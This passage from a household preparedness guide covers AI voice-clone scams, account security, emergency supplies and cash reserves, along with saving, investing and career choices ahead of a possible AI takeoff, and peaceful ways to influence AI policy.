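AI can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warns that criminals use such imitations to pose as a relative who urgently needs money. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, but the total includes fake investment schemes, so the typical loss to an imitated voice may be much smaller.

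The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase. They should choose it in person and avoid anything a stranger could find online, such as a pet's name.

The main weakness of a code word is that frightened people forget to ask for it. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes a call to Jennifer DeStefano in which criminals imitated her 15-year-old daughter's voice and demanded a ransom. The daughter was safe on a ski trip. DeStefano later told US senators that people almost never stop a desperate relative to check who is speaking.

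To make the check easier to remember, a family can link it to money by agreeing that nobody sends money or reads out a security code until they have hung up and called the relative back on a number they already had. This works even if everyone has forgotten the code word. If the relative doesn't answer, they can call someone likely to be near the relative.

The FBI's 2024 notice also suggests looking for distorted hands or unnatural movements in videos. Newer fakes have fewer of these flaws, so their absence is no longer good evidence that a video is real.

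### Accounts and documents

Email is usually the most urgent account to secure, because someone who controls it can reset the passwords of many other accounts. Bank and mobile phone accounts should come next.

Britain's NCSC recommends using passkeys wherever a service supports them. A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager, and the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. It works only with the real website, so a fake one can't trick the owner into giving it away. For services without passkeys, the NCSC advises using a password manager and two-step verification, which usually means confirming a login with a code. The FBI warns people never to give such a code to anyone who asks for it by email or text.

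People who use passkeys still depend on the security of their devices and on good ways to recover an account, the NCSC's Dave Chismon says in Help Net Security's *Users advised to drop passwords and make room for passkeys*. A person whose only passkey is on a lost phone could be locked out during an emergency, so it is worth setting up a second device and printing any recovery codes.

A household should keep copies of identity documents, insurance policies and recent bank statements. If a cyberattack damaged a bank's records, last month's statement would help a customer show what was in the account. The household should back up family photographs and other irreplaceable files to a drive that stays unplugged between backups, because an attacker who takes over a computer can also destroy files on any connected drive. The drive needs a password in case it is stolen.

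### Food, water and cash

On 22 October 2026, the British government launched Be Ready, a campaign that asks households to prepare for three days without essential services. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026) lists the recommended supplies: three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no cooking or refrigeration, medicines, a torch, a radio that works without mains power, a charged power bank, and cash in notes and coins.

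Other authorities recommend different amounts, partly because they expect different emergencies. The US government's *Build A Kit* advises a gallon of water (3.8 litres) per person per day for "several days", for drinking and sanitation. The UK government's earlier page, *Get prepared for emergencies*, suggests 10 litres a day as a more comfortable amount that includes basic cooking and washing. WREMO, the emergency management office for New Zealand's earthquake-prone Wellington region, recommends supplies for seven days. The EU wants households to manage for at least 72 hours, according to Euronews (2025).

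| Advice | Period used here | Water for four people |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, October 2026 | 3 days | 36 litres, for drinking only |
| United States | 3 days | 45 litres, for drinking and sanitation |
| Britain, earlier figure for comfort | 3 days | 120 litres, with basic cooking and washing |
| Wellington region | 7 days | 84 litres, at Britain's three litres a day |

Three days of supplies is a sensible minimum. A week would be better for a household with enough space, since the attack on Britain's benefits agency was still disrupting services on the fifth day. In a pandemic, the taps would probably keep running but people might want to avoid shops, so two or three weeks of food the household eats anyway and a well-fitting respirator for each person would be more useful than extra water.

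Enough cash for a week's food and travel would help a household cope if card payments failed. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting raised that possibility on the day the guidance came out, asking, "How would we cope if the payment systems at the local supermarket went down?", according to Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*. Keeping much more cash at home would mainly risk theft.

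The most useful preparations for some households are free. The government advises writing important phone numbers, medicines and doses on paper. Households with children under five can join Britain's Priority Services Register, which tells gas, electricity and water suppliers that a customer may need extra help. Neighbours can exchange phone numbers and agree who will check on whom. A household should also print the official checklist, because a website may be offline when people need it. Around the time of the launch, the government took down some of its websites as a precaution after the discovery of a security flaw.

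NDTV Profit's *UK Preparing For Emergency?* cites government research in which only 13% of people in Britain felt prepared for a loss of essential services and 84% wanted more information. The campaign doesn't expect everyone to complete the list, and it suggests that people with spare supplies donate them to households that can't afford any.

### Three months of spending

A longer disruption is more likely to threaten a household's income than its water supply. Suppose a household spends $4,000 a month and has $12,000 saved. The money would last three months without income if it were in a savings account. If it were in shares, it would last 1.8 months after a 40% fall in their price, or 4.5 months after a 50% rise.

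If the rise and the fall were equally likely, the shares would cover 3.15 months on average, slightly more than cash. But the average is a poor guide for someone who has to pay rent. If the household loses its income for three months, the fall leaves it $4,800 short, and it might have to borrow at a high interest rate or move out. The rise leaves it with $6,000 more than it needs, which matters much less.

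If there is no takeoff, cash will probably earn less than shares. The ten-year figures below are in today's money and assume shares return 5% a year above inflation and savings accounts return 1%.

| Use of the $12,000 | Shares fall 40% | Shares rise 50% | No takeoff, after ten years | Savings stop mattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in cash | 3 months | 3 months | $13,300 | No difference |
| Half cash, half shares | 2.4 months | 3.75 months | $16,400 | No difference |
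| All in shares | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | $19,500 | No difference |
| Spent on a holiday | Nothing left | Nothing left | Nothing left | The household has had the holiday |

Holding cash for ten years would cost this household about $6,300 in lost growth, but one year would cost only about $480. The household can therefore hold cash while the danger seems high, and invest some of it later if the alarm proves false. A household with $30,000 has an easier choice, because it can keep $12,000 in cash and invest the rest.

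Savings could stop mattering, either because AI had made everyone rich or because nobody had survived. That possibility is a reason for a household to spend more beforehand, but it doesn't affect the choice between cash and shares.

Many households have much less than $12,000 saved. Starting from zero, a household that saves $200 a month would need five years to reach that amount, so it should aim for one month's spending first. It can also list the payments it would cancel if it lost an income. If cancelling them cut its spending from $4,000 to $3,000 a month, $12,000 would last four months instead of three.

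### Debt and insurance

Expensive debt makes holding cash less attractive. If the same household owes $3,000 on a credit card at 22%, it pays $660 a year in interest. Paying off the card would leave $9,000, enough for two and a quarter months. This makes sense if both earners' jobs seem safe. If one of them expects to lose a job soon, it may be worth keeping the cash and paying the card off more slowly, because a bank might not lend the money back to someone without a salary.

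Borrowing more because debts may soon stop mattering is a bad bet. The household could lose its home if it is wrong, and would gain only a little extra enjoyment beforehand if it is right.

Households should check their insurance before a job ends, especially in the United States, where many people get health insurance through an employer. If replacing it cost $800 a month, the example household would spend $4,800 a month and its savings would last two and a half months, so it should find out the price before deciding how much cash to keep. Fires, floods and illness will still happen during a takeoff, so a household shouldn't cancel its ordinary insurance to buy supplies or shares.

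### Stop saving, buy AI shares or spend now

People who expect powerful AI soon sometimes recommend much bigger changes. Each recommendation depends on an assumption about what the world will be like afterwards.

| Advice | What has to be true | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stop saving for retirement | AI will make savings unnecessary or useless before the person retires | The person is poor in old age |
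| Buy AI shares | AI companies will earn more than investors already expect, and small shareholders will keep the gains | The household loses part of its savings, perhaps along with its income |
| Spend now | Money will buy much less extra happiness later than it does today | The household has no reserve in a crisis |

People could need their savings more than ever after transformative AI arrives, because they could lose their jobs to it without getting another income. A common rule of thumb assumes that savings would be worthless by then, and tells people to reduce retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI arrives before they retire. Someone who normally saves $500 a month and thinks there is a 40% chance of this would save $300. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, they will have only 60% of what they had planned to retire on.

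A short break from retirement saving is easier to defend. A 30-year-old who skips twelve monthly payments of $500 would have about $33,000 less at age 65, in today's money, assuming a 5% annual return after inflation. Most people could make up that loss. Someone with no emergency savings could reasonably accept it to build up a few months of cash, since money in retirement accounts is often hard to withdraw in a crisis. They should still save enough to get their employer's full matching contribution, because they would lose that money immediately. Emptying an existing pension is much worse. In the United States, a person who withdraws early usually owes income tax and a 10% penalty.

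The strongest reason to own AI shares is as insurance against losing a job to AI. If that happens, the companies that sell AI may become more valuable, so the shares could rise just when the salary stops. But AI companies could also do badly in a takeoff. A government might halt their research, a rival might steal their best model, or competition might cut prices so far that customers get most of the benefit. Investors already expect rapid growth, so a company's shares could fall even if it does very well. Anyone who wants this insurance should buy the shares only with money beyond the three-month reserve. People who own a broad share fund already hold many of these companies, and people who work for an AI company already depend on its success.

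Some investors go further and expect whatever people own during a takeoff to determine their share of civilisation's wealth for centuries. For that to happen, power would have to be so concentrated that people without shares could never gain any of the wealth, yet the most powerful owners would have to respect the claim of someone who had invested $12,000. It is much more likely that a future government would change the rules, or that such a small investment wouldn't matter.

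The advice to spend now is partly right. A holiday will be easier to afford later if AI brings abundance, and there may be no chance to take one if it brings disaster. But a $3,000 holiday would cut the example household's reserve from three months to two and a quarter. A household with a sufficient reserve can take the trip. The argument is stronger for visiting an elderly parent, because the visit costs little and the opportunity will pass whatever happens to AI.

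### Which futures to prepare for

There is a good argument for mostly ignoring AI in personal decisions. If everyone becomes rich or everyone dies, it won't matter whether a family installed solar panels or saved for university. A family's choices matter most if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, so families should plan for that outcome.

This argument leaves out disasters that people survive. A family could live through a pandemic, a month of failed payments or a year without work, and would fare much better if it had prepared.

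Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a fairly ordinary future, a 20% chance to a severe but survivable disruption, and a 30% chance to futures in which nothing the household does for itself affects the outcome. The person can ignore that last 30% when deciding what to do. Within the remaining 70%, the chance of the ordinary future rises from 50% to about 71%, and the chance of the disruption rises from 20% to about 29%.

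The ordinary future makes up 71% of the cases that matter, so households should still plan for it when making most expensive choices, such as whether to go to university or buy a house. But the disruption makes up the other 29%, which is far more than enough to justify storing water or keeping three months' spending in cash. This result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the disruption had only a 5% chance and the ordinary future 65%, the disruption would still make up 7% of the cases that matter, enough to justify an evening's work on passwords.

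### Keeping a job, retraining or moving

There is almost no direct evidence about which career choices would help in a fast takeoff, because nobody has lived through one. The Stanford study that found lower employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI shows where trouble may be starting, but not whether people who retrained or changed occupation did better. The comparison below therefore rests mostly on reasoning.

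| Choice | Why it might help | Cost if there is no takeoff | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present job | Income continues while employers adapt | None, unless a better job was available | The employer closes the whole department |
| Retrain full-time | Leads to work that AI does less well | Fees and lost pay | AI learns the new work first |
| Work that needs physical presence | Robots are still clumsy | Often a period of lower pay | Many other people have the same idea |
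| Licensed work | The law requires a qualified person | Years of training | Fewer licensed people can do all the work |
| Work based on trust | Clients want someone they know | Little, if built up alongside a job | Clients can no longer afford it |

For most people with a job, the best first step is to keep it. Employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so someone who resigns to look for safer work could struggle to find any. Staying employed also helps build a reserve. A person who earns $5,000 a month after tax and spends $4,000 can save about a week's spending each month. While employed, they can learn to use the AI tools their employer is adopting and ask for more work that involves meeting clients, handling equipment or taking responsibility for decisions.

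Retraining full-time is risky because it takes so long. A one-year course with $10,000 in fees would cost this person $70,000, including lost pay. If it raised their income by $500 a month, they would need almost 12 years to recover the cost, even without a takeoff. In a takeoff, the labour market might have changed completely by the time they graduated. They would lose much less on a short evening course if it proved useless. A young person without a job has less pay to lose, but should still prefer an apprenticeship or another course that includes paid work.

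Forethought compares today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person, which is a reason to expect electricians and care workers to keep their jobs longer than people who work only on a screen. But they could face competition from people leaving other jobs. If an economy has ten office workers for every tradesperson, and one office worker in twenty moves into a trade, the number of tradespeople rises by half. Their pay would probably fall, especially if their customers had also lost income.

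A licence protects an occupation better than it protects each person in it. If AI lets one pharmacist check as many prescriptions as four do now, the law may still require a pharmacist, but a pharmacy that employs four would need only one. Most licensed professions also take too long to qualify for once a takeoff has begun, but people who have let a licence lapse could renew it fairly cheaply.

Trust takes years to build too, but anyone can start in their current job. An accountant could visit clients instead of only emailing them, and stay in touch with former colleagues who might recommend them. Couples should consider whether both their incomes depend on the same employer or the same kind of work. If so, it may be worth one of them changing jobs, even for slightly less pay, provided they have the new contract before they resign.

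Statistical agencies could provide better evidence quite soon by following people who lose jobs in the most exposed occupations and publishing what they did next, how long it took and what they earned. If people who moved into physical work recovered their income much faster than those who looked for similar office jobs, the case for switching to it would be far stronger.

### Helping to influence the outcome

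Stored food can't protect a household from the worst outcomes, so some people will want to help prevent them. The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* suggests working on policy or technical safety, contributing to public discussion and donating. It recommends acting urgently despite uncertainty. People who can't help now can prepare to help later, since powerful AI may take longer than expected to arrive.

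**Contacting a legislator** takes perhaps half an hour, so even a small chance of success may make it worthwhile. A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, commented on the article that their representative's office said repeated calls and emails had made it more aware of the risks. This is weak evidence, because it is one campaigner's account and greater awareness may not change a vote. A specific request is easier to act on than a general warning. For example, a constituent could ask a legislator to support a law that requires AI companies to report how fast their research is moving, then call again in a month to ask what happened.

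**Lending expertise.** Hospitals, water companies and small clinics will need people who know how to do the work. A retired pump operator or network engineer could offer to be on call and complete any background checks and refresher training now. Volunteers who first turn up during the emergency are less helpful, because busy staff would have to stop and train them. A nurse or teacher who can't take on more work could still help a local group find out which neighbours would need help.

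**Changing jobs.** The article lists entry-level fellowships in AI policy, technical research and journalism, and notes that safety organisations also need managers and operations staff. In a takeoff lasting a year, people would have little time to learn a new profession, so they should look for roles that use the skills they already have. A computer security specialist could help protect model weights, for example, and an experienced civil servant could join the team that receives incident reports. Unpaid leave or a temporary transfer is safer than resigning, because it lets people return if the new job doesn't work out. People who already work at an AI company may be more useful staying there, especially if they can report a danger through a protected channel.

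**Donating early.** Money helps most if an organisation has time to use it. Suppose an evaluation group needs four months to hire and train someone, and a takeoff lasts twelve. A donation in the first month would pay for about eight months of useful work, but the same donation six months later would pay for only two. Donors who wait will know more about what is needed, so they could reasonably give some money now and keep the rest for later. They should ask how the organisation would use the money in the next six months. The AI Futures Project says many safety organisations are short of money, but it also asks for donations itself, so donors should check this claim with someone who doesn't benefit. They shouldn't give away their emergency reserve.

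The AI Futures Project also warns readers against "extreme uncooperative actions", and says, "If something seems very bad on common-sense ethical views, don't do it." Attacking a data centre, threatening researchers or stealing a model would all be examples. Someone who believes that everyone may die could persuade themselves that almost anything is justified, and they could be wrong about the danger or about what an attack would achieve. Such mistakes become more likely as more people trust their own judgement in this way. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that violence was necessary, about ten would attack someone. Their attacks would make it harder for governments and companies to take peaceful critics seriously, and for rival states to cooperate.

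### Common mistakes

Panic buying can create the shortage people are afraid of. If a shop has 120 packs of bottled water and customers take three each instead of one, it can supply only 40 people instead of 120. British ministers launched Be Ready quietly to avoid repeating the shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026). A family of four can collect its 36 litres by buying four or five two-litre bottles a week for a month. If the situation seems more urgent, it can fill clean containers from the tap without reducing the shops' supply.

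People can also act on a rumour before checking it. After the British launch, messages with the national flag and government branding spread on social media and WhatsApp, and some people wondered whether the country was preparing for war. UKNIP's *UK Government's 72-Hour Emergency Advice Explained* points out that the government had not predicted a disaster within 72 hours. Streeting said no specific threat had prompted the advice and that people should be "alert but not alarmed".

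Such rumours could be much harder to judge in a takeoff, because AI can produce thousands of messages that seem to come from different people, so a hundred posts repeating a claim are no better evidence than one. Before moving money or leaving home, people should check the news on an official site or with a broadcaster, without using a link in the message to get there. If the authorities tell them directly to evacuate, they should go.

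The most damaging mistakes are irreversible decisions based on a forecast. Forecasters have moved their dates for powerful AI by years within a few months, so someone who sells a home because of the current estimate may regret it when the estimate changes. Some people also recommend delaying children because AI will improve fertility treatment, or postponing painful medical treatment because a better cure will soon exist. If these advances come late, a person may have lost the chance to have a child, or the illness may have become harder to treat. A doctor's advice about the treatments that exist today is a much better basis for either decision.
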